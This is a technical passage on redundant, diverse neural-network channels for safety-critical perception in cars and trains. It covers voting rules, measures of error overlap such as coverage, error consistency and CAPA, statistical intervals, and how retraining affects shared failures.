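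At least one of the three models was right on 99.34% of the images, so the right answer was usually available but often in the minority. Machida shows that for a vote to beat the best model, the inputs that only the best model gets wrong must outnumber those that only it gets right. This is hard to satisfy when one model is much better than the others. The condition is slightly pessimistic because it also counts cases in which two models give different wrong answers. In those cases there is no majority, and the voter could withhold its output.

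### Soft voting and weights based on safety

*Soft voting* uses more of the information in the models' outputs. It adds up the probabilities the models assign to each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.51 to a speed limit of 70 and 0.49 to a limit of 20, while a third assigns 0.95 to 20. A majority vote returns 70, but soft voting returns 20. Soft voting helps if the probabilities reflect how often the models are right. If they don't, one overconfident model can outweigh two correct ones.

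A designer can also give some models more weight than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) bases the weights on how dangerous each model's mistakes are. The paper scores every possible confusion between two German traffic signs. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing scores 0, a minor error scores 1, and reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 scores 10. A model's risk is its average score over the test images, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk.

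One study trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same images. It used half of a test set of 12,630 images to set each model's voting weight and compared the voting rules on the other half. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
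| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Vote with weights from GPT-4o | 98.24% | 15 | 42 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft vote with safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

Soft voting with safety weights made the fewest severe and minor errors, but it made only six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 alone on about 6,300 images. This difference is too small to support a safety claim without a larger test. The majority vote made twice as many minor errors as the best single model, which is roughly what one would expect from Machida's condition.

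How a voting rule handles disagreement among all three models can affect accuracy. In these cases, the majority voter used the output of AlexNet, the least accurate model. Gao and colleagues also tried weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419, which the language model GPT-4o suggested. With these weights, any two models still outvote the third, so the result differs from a majority vote only when all three disagree, when the voter uses EfficientNetB0's output instead. That change alone accounts for the rise in accuracy from 97.88% to 98.24%, or about 23 images.

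The safety weights have the opposite effect if the voter uses only each model's chosen class. EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is more than half of the total, so that model always wins and the other two have no influence. The results reported for this rule should therefore be identical to EfficientNetB0's, but the accuracy is a percentage point lower, at 97.13%, and there are 16 severe errors instead of 17. At least one of the figures must be wrong. An assessor can catch this kind of degenerate vote by checking whether any single weight exceeds the sum of the others.

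### Why exact comparison fails

Engineers who duplicate conventional computers often compare the outputs bit by bit. Two healthy processors running the same program on the same data should produce identical results, so any difference indicates a fault. With two different neural networks, this test would raise an alarm almost continually. Both may find the same pedestrian, but with bounding boxes that differ in width by three pixels and confidence values of 0.91 and 0.88.

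*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes a *semantic comparison*, in which two outputs match if they lead to the same conclusion within a stated tolerance, for example the same kind of object with a confidence above some threshold. The paper applies this to copies of a single network, each given a slightly altered input, such as an image with a little random noise. The alteration changes the network's calculations but should not change the right answer. The method is meant to detect both random hardware faults and the model's own mistakes. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) is a tool that runs two or three copies of the object detector YOLOv4 in this way.

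Giving two copies of a model different versions of the same input is an easy way to detect hardware faults, but small alterations may reveal few of the model's own mistakes. Machida tested a network on 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs, of which it misread 130. With noise added, it still misread all but about three of those 130, so β for this kind of input diversity is about 0.98. Stronger alterations produce more diversity, but they also cause new errors. When he rotated the images, the network misread 31 of the 45 stop signs, including the 3 it had misread in the originals. A voter comparing a copy that read the original images with one that read the rotated images would have reported 28 disagreements and caught none of the original errors.

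The tolerance for differences between outputs is also a safety parameter. If it is too tight, the system keeps stopping for harmless differences, and if it is too loose, the system counts outputs as agreeing despite real errors.

### Matching boxes before voting on them

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, and two detectors may return different numbers of them. Before it can count votes, the voter has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida use a common measure called *intersection over union*, or IoU, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. They treat boxes as the same object if the class is the same and the IoU reaches 0.5. The voter then applies one of three rules:

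- An *affirmative* vote keeps every object that at least one detector found.
- A *consensus* vote keeps an object if enough detectors found it, usually about half.
- A *unanimous* vote keeps only objects that every detector found.

These correspond roughly to 1-out-of-n, majority and n-out-of-n voting, but matching the detections adds another way to fail. Two boxes of equal size, offset horizontally by a third of their width, have an IoU of 0.5. Pedestrians' boxes are narrow, so a small sideways error can cause two correct detections of one person to be counted as two objects with one vote each. A unanimous vote would then discard both.

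The names of the rules are ambiguous. Nagao and Machida define consensus as agreement by at least half of the detectors, so with two detectors one vote is enough, as in affirmative voting. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022), which concerns medical video, requires a majority for consensus, so two detectors must both agree, as in unanimous voting. If a safety case refers only to "consensus voting", readers can't tell whether one detector can trigger the brakes.

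Nagao and Machida tested the rules on images from a driving simulator. They scored each system by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. Their first detector scored 0.522 and the best of the five scored 0.588. With four detectors, affirmative voting scored 0.588, consensus voting 0.609 and unanimous voting 0.493. With a fifth, consensus voting fell to 0.559, probably because the rule then required three votes instead of two. Of these combinations, only consensus voting with four detectors scored higher than the best single detector.

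Adding cameras lowered the score under all three rules. With one detector and five cameras it fell to 0.387 for affirmative voting and 0.308 for unanimous voting, although at least one of the five views was right more often than the centre view alone. The additional cameras were only 30 or 60 centimetres to the side, but Nagao and Machida scored all of them against the objects' boxes as seen from the centre, which are in slightly different places. This kind of input diversity is of little use until the system converts the views to common coordinates.

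Rules that developers choose for accuracy can also be wrong for safety. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards any object found by only one of its three detectors, because such detections are generally false. That is sensible for labelling video, but in a car the rule could occasionally discard a real pedestrian whom the other two detectors missed.

### Rejecting doubtful outputs on a railway

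A voter can also withhold its output when the versions agree too little. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), from HTW Berlin, tested this on finding the track ahead of a train. Three networks with different architectures each classified every pixel of an image as part of the train's own track or not. The networks were trained on the same collection of images and tested on 2,328 images from a railway line in Norway.

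The study compared two ways of combining the networks' outputs. *Maximum confidence voting* uses the whole output of the network with the highest confidence. *Pixel majority voting* takes a separate majority vote on every pixel.

Maximum confidence voting cannot do better than the best network on a given image. It chose the best of the three outputs for 56.9% of the images and the worst for just over 10%. In a dark tunnel, two networks detected part of the track, but the voter chose the third network's empty output because it had a confidence of 1.0. Pixel majority voting was better than the best network on 32% of the images and worse than the worst on only 13 images, never by more than 0.01 in IoU. It can correct errors because networks that are all partly wrong are often wrong about different pixels.

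To decide when to reject the combined output, the researchers calculated a confidence from its pixel probabilities and multiplied it by the average IoU between the three pairs of network outputs, so that disagreement lowers the result. If the result falls below 0.56, the train should slow down or stop. This worked better than relying on the networks' own confidence, which almost never fell below about 0.5, even when a network's output did not overlap the real track at all. The adjusted confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and tended to understate the output's quality, which is safer than overstating it.

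These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. Most of the images were simple, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same images they reported results on. They set it where the curve for average quality crosses the curve for the share of images accepted, which has no particular meaning for safety. A threshold for a real train should depend on how much worse it is to follow a wrong track than to stop unnecessarily.

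### A voter with a fallback path

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with a separate way of handling cases in which the networks may be unreliable. Several perception networks run in parallel, and each produces a list of objects with their class, position and orientation. A monitor compares these lists only for objects inside a zone around the car, so that harmless disagreements about distant objects don't stop it. The zone's size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the lists differ by more than the developers' hazard analysis allows, the voter excludes the inconsistent network.

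The fallback path groups laser measurements into clusters and fits a simple shape to each, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. It uses no machine learning. The car switches to this path when a second monitor classifies the scene as unlike the training data.

The team tested the monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so stopping was the only safe reaction.

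Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and report no error rates. They have not yet tested the automatic switch to the fallback path. If both networks miss the same object, their lists match and the comparison raises no alarm. The monitor for unfamiliar scenes is meant to cover some of these cases, but the decision to stop trusting machine learning then depends on another neural network.

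### The voter as a single point of failure

Every channel's output passes through the voter, so a fault in the voter can defeat all the channels. If the voter fails dangerously with probability v, the system fails with a probability of about v plus the probability that the channels fail together. Suppose the channels fail together once in 100 million demands and the voter fails once in a million. The system then fails about once in a million demands, which removes almost all the benefit of the diverse channels.

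Some rules don't need a central voter. In a 1-out-of-2 braking system, for example, each channel can have its own connection to the brakes, so no component has to combine their signals. When a rule does need a voter, engineers can duplicate it or run it on separate hardware, but a mistake in the voting rule would be in every copy.

A simple voter is easy to verify, but some voters in the recent studies match boxes, convert coordinates, multiply confidences and apply weights. Checking the code can show that a voter follows its rule, but not that an IoU of 0.5, a weight of 0.573 or a threshold of 0.56 is the right value. These values come from test data and need the same scrutiny as the networks. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* uses learned weights to merge boxes, so its voter is itself a trained model.

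### Computing cost and delay

Each additional version needs roughly as much computing as running it alone, and a vehicle has limited processors and power. Running versions in parallel need not add much delay, but voting can't finish until the slowest version does. In Doran and Reif's experiment, the fully connected network took 8 microseconds per image and the convolutional networks took between 328 and 1,161. Adding the fast network to a slow one adds almost no delay, whereas adding the slowest network to one of the others more than triples the wait.

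Waiting also reduces the number of images a system can process. *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems* (Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida, 2021) models a system in which a network that finishes early stands idle until the other is done and the comparison unit is free. It compares two networks, each with its own sensor, with a single network that handles both sensors in turn. At similar input rates, the two networks delivered about 1.4 times as many compared results as the single network. The model assumes that processing times vary widely, so networks with nearly constant running times should lose less to waiting.

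Any delay adds to the stopping distance. At 50 kilometres per hour a car travels about 14 metres per second, so 100 milliseconds of extra processing adds 1.4 metres. If a voter also waits for several frames to agree before it brakes, the distance grows with every frame. A detection that comes too late is also a miss, so a developer has to measure the combined system's missed hazards at the moment when braking would still have helped.

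## Measuring how far models' errors overlap

The best choice of versions and voting rule depends on how often the versions are wrong about the same input. Developers can count these shared errors if they know the right answer for every test input. Suppose two networks, A and B, sort the same 10,000 road images into ten classes, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". A is wrong on 200 images, B on 300, and both on 120.

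| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,620 | 180 | 9,800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Researchers have proposed many ways to combine these four counts into one number. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten of them. The table below lists the most useful measures for two models, with the value each has when the models' errors are independent.

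| Measure | Calculation | Result | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident failure rate | 120 / 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Overlap α | 120 / 200 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.0114 / 0.0239 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Q-statistic | (9,620 × 120 − 180 × 80) / (9,620 × 120 + 180 × 80) | 0.975 | 0 |
| Error consistency κ | (0.974 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Disagreement | (180 + 80) / 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.049 |
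| Coverage | 1 − 120 / 10,000 | 0.988 | 0.9994 |
| Certainty | 9,620 / 10,000 | 0.962 | 0.951 |

The *coincident failure rate*, also called the double-fault measure, is the share of images that both networks get wrong. A system that needs only one of the two networks to be right fails at this rate. Here it is 20 times what it would be if the networks erred independently, though still lower than A's error rate of 0.02.

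An *overlap* α of 0.60 means that B repeats 60% of A's errors and gets the other 40% right. α is easy to interpret but does not indicate how many errors there are. It would also be 0.60 if A made 2,000 errors and B repeated 1,200 of them.

Machida introduced two measures that work for any number of models. *Coverage* is the share of images that at least one model gets right. It rewards accuracy as well as diversity. On handwritten digits, neural networks that differed only in architecture reached a coverage of 99.71%, higher than the 99.34% of his three very different kinds of model. *Certainty* is the share of images that all models get right, which is how often a rule requiring unanimity would give the right answer.

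*Error correlation* takes the excess of coincident failures over chance and divides it by the standard deviations of the two error events. With p_A and p_B for the error rates and p_AB for the coincident failure rate,

ρ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

The *Q-statistic* has the same sign as ρ and is never closer to zero. It is simpler to calculate but quickly approaches 1 when errors are rare. If A and B shared only 60 errors instead of 120, Q would still be 0.89.

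Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* to compare the mistakes of neural networks with those of people. They applied Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic for agreement between two human raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong. Two accurate models agree on most images because both are usually right. A and B are both right or both wrong on 97.4% of the images, but chance alone would give 95.12%. κ is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ is a rescaled covariance, here 2 × 0.0114 / 0.0488, so κ and ρ differ only in their scaling and are equal when the two error rates are equal.

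### A worse model can look more diverse

*Disagreement* is the share of images on which exactly one network is right. Its practical attraction is that a car can count how often two outputs differ on the road, where nobody has labelled the images. But it is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a fault in B's software makes it wrong on 500 more images, all of which A gets right:

| Measure | Original B | B with 500 extra errors |
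|---|---|---|
| Coincident failure rate | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Overlap α | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Q-statistic | 0.975 | 0.905 |
| Error consistency κ | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Disagreement | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| Coverage | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Certainty | 0.962 | 0.912 |

The damaged network catches none of A's errors that the original missed, yet the pair now scores as more diverse on disagreement, ρ, Q and κ. A developer who selected models for high disagreement would choose the damaged network.

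Disagreement also doesn't measure how many errors the models share. Two networks that make 130 errors each and share none have a disagreement of 0.026, the same as two networks that make 1,130 errors each and share 1,000.

### Correlation depends on the error rates

A correlation of 0.48 can describe very different systems. If two models each err on 10% of inputs, they fail together about five times as often as independent models would. If they each err on 0.1%, they fail together about 480 times as often. A low correlation also does not make a pair safe. Two models that are each wrong on 12% of images, with perfectly independent errors, fail together on 1.44% of them, more often than A and B do.

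Unequal error rates also limit how high ρ and κ can go. If B repeated all 200 of A's errors, it would be useless as a backup and α would correctly be 1, but ρ would be only 0.81 and κ only 0.80. For this reason, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ cannot be high when two accuracies differ substantially.

Suppose one model copies another's result, right or wrong, with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two models are equally accurate, κ is the copying probability that would produce the observed overlap. If their accuracies differ, the probability depends on which model copies. B would have to copy A on 58% of images, but A would have to copy B on only 39%.

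For very accurate models, κ can be falsely reassuring in small tests. It is exactly 0, the value for independence, whenever one model makes no errors and the other makes some. This would happen in about one in seven random samples of 100 from the 10,000 images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 test items and accuracies of no more than 90%. That is reasonable advice for comparing models with people, but a safety engineer cannot choose less accurate models to make κ more reliable.

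### Coincident failures on hazardous inputs

A safety argument about braking needs the probability that both networks fail when a pedestrian is in the car's path, not the overall rate of 0.012. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images show a pedestrian in the car's path, and both networks classify 50 of those as "empty road". The coincident failure rate on hazardous inputs is then 0.05, about four times the overall rate. The other 70 shared errors might not affect braking, for example if both networks mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian.

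The overall rate also depends on how many easy images the test set contains. If the developer adds 90,000 images of empty motorway that both networks get right, the coincident failure rate falls from 0.012 to 0.0012 and the ratio to independence rises from 20 to 200, although the networks have not changed. The rate of 50 missed pedestrians in 1,000 also stays the same. A safety case should therefore state which inputs its overlap figure covers and which errors it counts.

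Wrong labels can raise or lower the count of shared errors. If an annotator labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, two networks that correctly output "pedestrian" appear to fail together. If the annotator and both networks overlook a pedestrian in the dark, the count omits the shared error. When there are only a few shared errors, someone should inspect each one, as well as a sample of the images on which both networks match the label.

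### Whether the models give the same wrong answer

A voter can detect a shared error only if the two wrong answers differ, and none of the measures so far shows how often they do. Suppose A and B choose the same wrong class for 90 of their 120 shared errors. The rate of undetectable errors is then 0.009, and the rate of agreement when both are wrong is 90 / 120 = 0.75. If each network chose among the nine wrong classes at random, the rate of agreement would be 0.11.

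This chance level matters when comparing results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The average was 60% on one set of questions and 42.3% on another. The first set had three wrong options per question, so random errors would agree 33% of the time. Most questions in the second set had nine, and random errors would agree only 12.7% of the time. Relative to chance, the models therefore agreed more on the second set.

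Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a version of error consistency called CAPA that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Treating each image as a question with ten options, the observed agreement between A and B is (9,620 + 90) / 10,000 = 0.971. Chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 / 9, or about 0.9507, and CAPA is

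(0.971 − 0.9507) / (1 − 0.9507) ≈ 0.41.

This is lower than the κ of 0.47 because 30 of the shared errors no longer count as agreement. With only two classes, CAPA reduces to κ.

CAPA can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each class, so two models that narrowly prefer different classes count as similar. This is useful for judging how alike the models are, but a car that acts on the most probable class behaves differently depending on whether its model narrowly prefers "pedestrian" or "empty road".

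### How well the measures predict a vote

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether diversity measures could help a designer choose a good team of classifiers. They built 14,700 teams of three simple classifiers for a breast-cancer data set, giving each classifier a different subset of ten features. They then compared each measure with the majority vote's improvement over the team's best member. The strongest rank correlation was 0.38, and the correlation for ρ was −0.21. They concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value in this experiment.

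The 0.38 was for *coincident failure diversity*. For two models, this is the share of images that only one model gets wrong, out of all the images that at least one gets wrong. For A and B it is 260 / 380 = 0.68. In a further experiment, the double-fault measure best predicted the accuracy of the vote itself. For teams of nine neural networks classifying speech sounds, the rank correlation was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that only two of ten measures tracked the accuracy of majority votes reasonably well: double fault and the variance across inputs in the share of models that are right. For A and B, that variance is 0.018.

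Double fault does well because the failure probability of a three-version majority vote depends directly on the pairwise coincident failure rates, as the formula in the previous section shows. Averages of other measures can miss these shared failures. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's examples, three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 objects, their average error correlation is slightly negative (−0.06), and at least one is right on every object. Yet a majority vote is right on only 17 objects, because two of the classifiers fail together on eight.

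A developer who already has every model's outputs on the test set has little reason to predict the result of a vote from a diversity measure, because they can run the vote on those outputs. They can then compare the result with what they would expect if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes this comparison with "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the expected gain that voting actually delivers.

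### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

A road image often contains several objects, and a detector can find some and miss others, so counting whole images as right or wrong is too coarse. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole image right, so the image adds nothing to coverage or certainty.

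Nagao and Machida therefore defined both measures object by object. For each image x, let O(x) be the set of all real objects plus all false detections by any of the detectors. Then

- Cov_OD = 1 − the average over all images of the share of O(x) that *every* detector gets wrong
- Cer_OD = 1 − the average over all images of the share of O(x) that *at least one* detector gets wrong

The image with the dog has a Cov_OD of 2/3 and a Cer_OD of 1/3. An image with no objects and no false detections counts as fully correct.

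In their simulator study, they calculated both measures on 2,000 images, adding five detectors one at a time: YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. For each set, the table also gives the mean average precision (mAP) of the best of the three voting rules and of the best single detector.

| Detectors | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Best voted mAP | Best single mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
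| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Adding a second detector halves the share of uncovered errors, from 0.194 to 0.096, while adding a fifth reduces it by only 0.006. Cer_OD falls with every added detector because it requires all of them to be right. Better coverage did not reliably improve the voted result. Coverage was highest with five detectors, but every voting method then scored lower than RetinaNet alone.

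Nagao and Machida also tried all 21 pairs and all 35 triples from a pool of seven detectors, three of them from the YOLO family. Pairs of YOLO models had a Cov_OD of about 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the best mixed pair, FCOS and SSD. But mixing architectures did not always help. SSD paired with a YOLO model covered no more than two YOLO models did, and SSD with YOLOv5n had the lowest Cov_OD of all, 0.842. Every pair that included FCOS reached at least 0.91.

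Only three of the 21 pairs and one of the 35 triples beat the mAP of RetinaNet, the best single detector. All four included RetinaNet, and they beat it by at most 0.005. The triple with the highest coverage (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, at 0.947) reached only 0.557 with its best voting rule.

False detections can raise Cov_OD even when no more real objects are found. Suppose an image contains four objects and the first detector finds three, so Cov_OD is 0.75. A second detector finds the same three and adds four false boxes. O(x) now has eight members, and only the missed object is an error of both detectors, so Cov_OD rises to 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. For a safety argument about missed pedestrians, the share of real pedestrians that every detector misses is a better measure.

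The same problem weakens the paper's advice on extending a pair. Nagao and Machida recommend adding the detector that has the lowest Cer_OD with both existing ones. But a low Cer_OD can mean either that a detector finds different objects or that it makes many mistakes. In their own results, YOLOv5n has a lower Cer_OD than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, but adding it to that pair gives lower coverage than adding YOLOv11n (0.937 versus 0.941).

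Five cameras feeding one detector reached a Cov_OD of 0.903, compared with 0.956 for five detectors sharing one camera. This is weak evidence that different models are better than different views, because every camera was scored against the centre view. That scoring reduced the detector's mAP from 0.522 to 0.206 for the camera furthest to the left. A correct box in a shifted view can count as both a missed object and a false detection. The false misses lower Cov_OD and the false detections can raise it, so it is unclear whether the reported value is too low or too high.

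### Which voters the reliability bounds hold for

Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of a voted system lies between Cer_OD and Cov_OD under any voting rule. Reliability here means the probability that the system does not output an error, so an mAP below Cer_OD does not contradict the claim. They base the upper bound on the argument that no voter can recover from an error that all the detectors share. The lower bound assumes that a voter never discards an object that all the detectors found correctly.

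The upper bound holds for voters that choose among the boxes the detectors report. It need not hold for voters that average boxes, which the study did not test. Suppose two detectors draw boxes of the right size, but one box is too far left by 40% of its width and the other is too far right by the same amount. Each has an IoU of 0.43 with the true box, so both are wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5, but averaging them gives the true box.

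The lower bound can fail even for a simple unanimous vote. If two detectors' boxes are each shifted from the true box by a quarter of its width, in opposite directions, each has an IoU of 0.6 with the true box and counts as correct. Their IoU with each other is 0.33, so the voter treats them as two different objects and discards both. Voters that withhold low-confidence outputs can also discard a detection that every detector got right. An affirmative vote avoids this problem.

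Reaching the upper bound would require a voter that picks the right detector for each object, which none of the three voting rules can do. The gap between Cer_OD and Cov_OD therefore shows how much the voter matters, but not how much of the gap a real voter can close.

### Estimates from a handful of shared errors

With 120 shared errors in 10,000 independently chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for the coincident failure rate runs from about 0.010 to 0.014, which is precise enough for most purposes. Better models share fewer errors, which makes the estimate less precise relative to its size. Suppose two improved networks make 20 and 30 errors on the same images and share three. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be 0.06, so three shared errors are strong evidence that the failures are dependent, but they give little information about how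 dependent they are. The 95% interval runs from 0.00006 to 0.0009 for the coincident failure rate and from 3% to 38% for α.

The precision of an estimate of α depends on the number of errors, not the number of images. If the better network made 20 errors and the other repeated none of them, a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that α is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 errors with no repeats, or about three million labelled images for a network that errs once in 10,000. Independence would require α to be as low as the second network's error rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* calculates that showing a correlation this low takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

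Klein and colleagues recommend calculating confidence intervals for κ by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and recalculating κ for each. This works well when there are many shared errors. If the test set contains none, neither does any resampled set, and the bootstrap interval for the coincident failure rate runs from zero to zero. An exact binomial interval avoids this mistake, giving an upper 95% limit of about 0.0003 for no shared errors in 10,000 images.

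All these calculations assume that the images are independent, but successive video frames are not. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames are less than six minutes of driving, and 120 shared errors could all come from one pedestrian that both networks missed for four seconds. A developer should count encounters instead of frames, or resample whole drives when bootstrapping. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* assumes that frames taken 10 metres apart are only weakly correlated, but a developer would have to check this for stationary traffic or a long stretch of fog.

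Choosing a pair for its low overlap introduces another bias. If a developer compares 21 pairs on one test set and keeps the one with the fewest shared errors, part of its advantage is likely to be luck. To estimate the chosen pair's overlap fairly, the developer needs to test it on new images.

### Measuring by operating condition

An average overlap can hide the conditions in which redundancy fails. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their percentages give the following overlaps by distance:

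| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

These figures count misses per object in every direction around the car, so they are not probabilities of failure on demand. ρ varies widely with distance. The overall value of 0.40 is two and a half times the value for nearby objects, but lower than the value for the distant objects that a fast car needs to see. As distance increases, ρ rises, but the other measure of dependence, the ratio of actual joint misses to those expected under independence, falls from 1.8 to 1.2. It falls because both detectors miss so many distant objects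 that many joint misses would occur even if their errors were independent. The figure that matters for safety is the share of objects that both detectors miss, which rises from 5% to 58%.

Weather can change which detector performs best. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tested three detectors under 4,201 combinations of conditions such as fog and low light. At one combination, the detector that scored best in clear conditions was the only one that fell below the required standard. When the researchers used one detector's results to predict where another would meet the standard, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. A developer therefore cannot test one version across the weather range and assume the others behave similarly.

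Confidence is also useful for dividing the data, because it is available to a voter during operation. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* sorted test images into eight groups by how uncertain two networks were about them. On handwritten letters, ρ was between 0.25 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group but practically 1 in the most confident groups, where the two networks were nearly always wrong on the same images. These shared, confident errors are the hardest for a voter to catch, although there may be few of them and wrong labels could explain some.

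Dividing the data by condition also makes the estimate for each condition less certain. If 120 shared errors are spread over 12 combinations of light and weather, each combination has ten on average, and the 95% interval for a count of ten is about 5 to 18. Rare conditions will often have none. A developer can collect more data for the conditions that matter most and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

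If one channel's failure rate is known overall but not in each condition, it is still possible to calculate a worst case for both channels failing together. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed a method for this in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004), while studying a nuclear reactor's protection system. They assign as many of that channel's failures as possible to the condition in which the other channel is most likely to fail, then to the next most likely, until the assigned failures add up to the overall rate.

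Suppose 80% of encounters with pedestrians happen by day, 15% at dusk and 5% at night, and channel A misses 0.1%, 0.5% and 5% of pedestrians in those conditions. Its overall miss rate is 0.4%. All that is known about channel B is that it misses 1% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint failure probability of 0.00004. In the worst case all of B's misses happen at night, where it would miss 20% of pedestrians, and the joint probability is

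0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0005,

or about 12 times as high.

The method assumes that the channels fail independently within each condition. Bishop and colleagues considered this plausible for hardware, where every demand of one type needed the same equipment to work. Night scenes vary more, since a pedestrian under a street lamp is easier to detect than one in dark clothing beside an unlit road. If both channels are more likely to miss the pedestrian in dark clothing, even the worst-case figure is too low.

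## Training networks that fail differently

If two networks make too many of the same errors, the developer can retrain one of them with something changed. The simplest change is a new random seed, which requires only more computing time. Stronger changes give the second network different training images, inputs, architecture or training objective, and the most direct one adds a penalty for shared errors. A new seed draws another model from the same population, with the same difficulty function θ, whereas the stronger changes are meant to change which inputs are hard. Most measurements of how well this works come from image classification, and few come from detecting objects on a road.

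### Seed, architecture and training data

Hanno Gottschalk, Matthias Rottmann and Maida Saltagic tested several of these changes side by side in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They used 145,600 images of handwritten letters from EMNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and machines. On each set they trained pairs of small convolutional networks. The two networks in a pair could differ in their training images (the same images or separate halves), their architecture (the same, or one network with an extra layer) and the rule for drawing their initial weights (the same or different). They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

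The table shows four of the combinations. The share of images that both networks get wrong follows from ρ and the average accuracy, assuming the two networks are equally accurate.

| What differed | Letters: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | Photographs: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw only | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
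| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| Images, architecture and weight rule | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or weight rule made practically no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors but also made them less accurate, so both networks still failed together on 6.5% of the letters, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. On photographs, pairs trained on separate images failed together more often than the other pairs, despite their lower correlation. Statistical tests rejected independence in every configuration.

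The paper states that every network learned from only half of the images, to keep the comparison fair, which should have made the accuracies about equal. The gap of six percentage points on photographs instead suggests that the networks with shared data had more images each. If so, ρ may have fallen partly because the networks with different data were weaker, and not only because their data differed.

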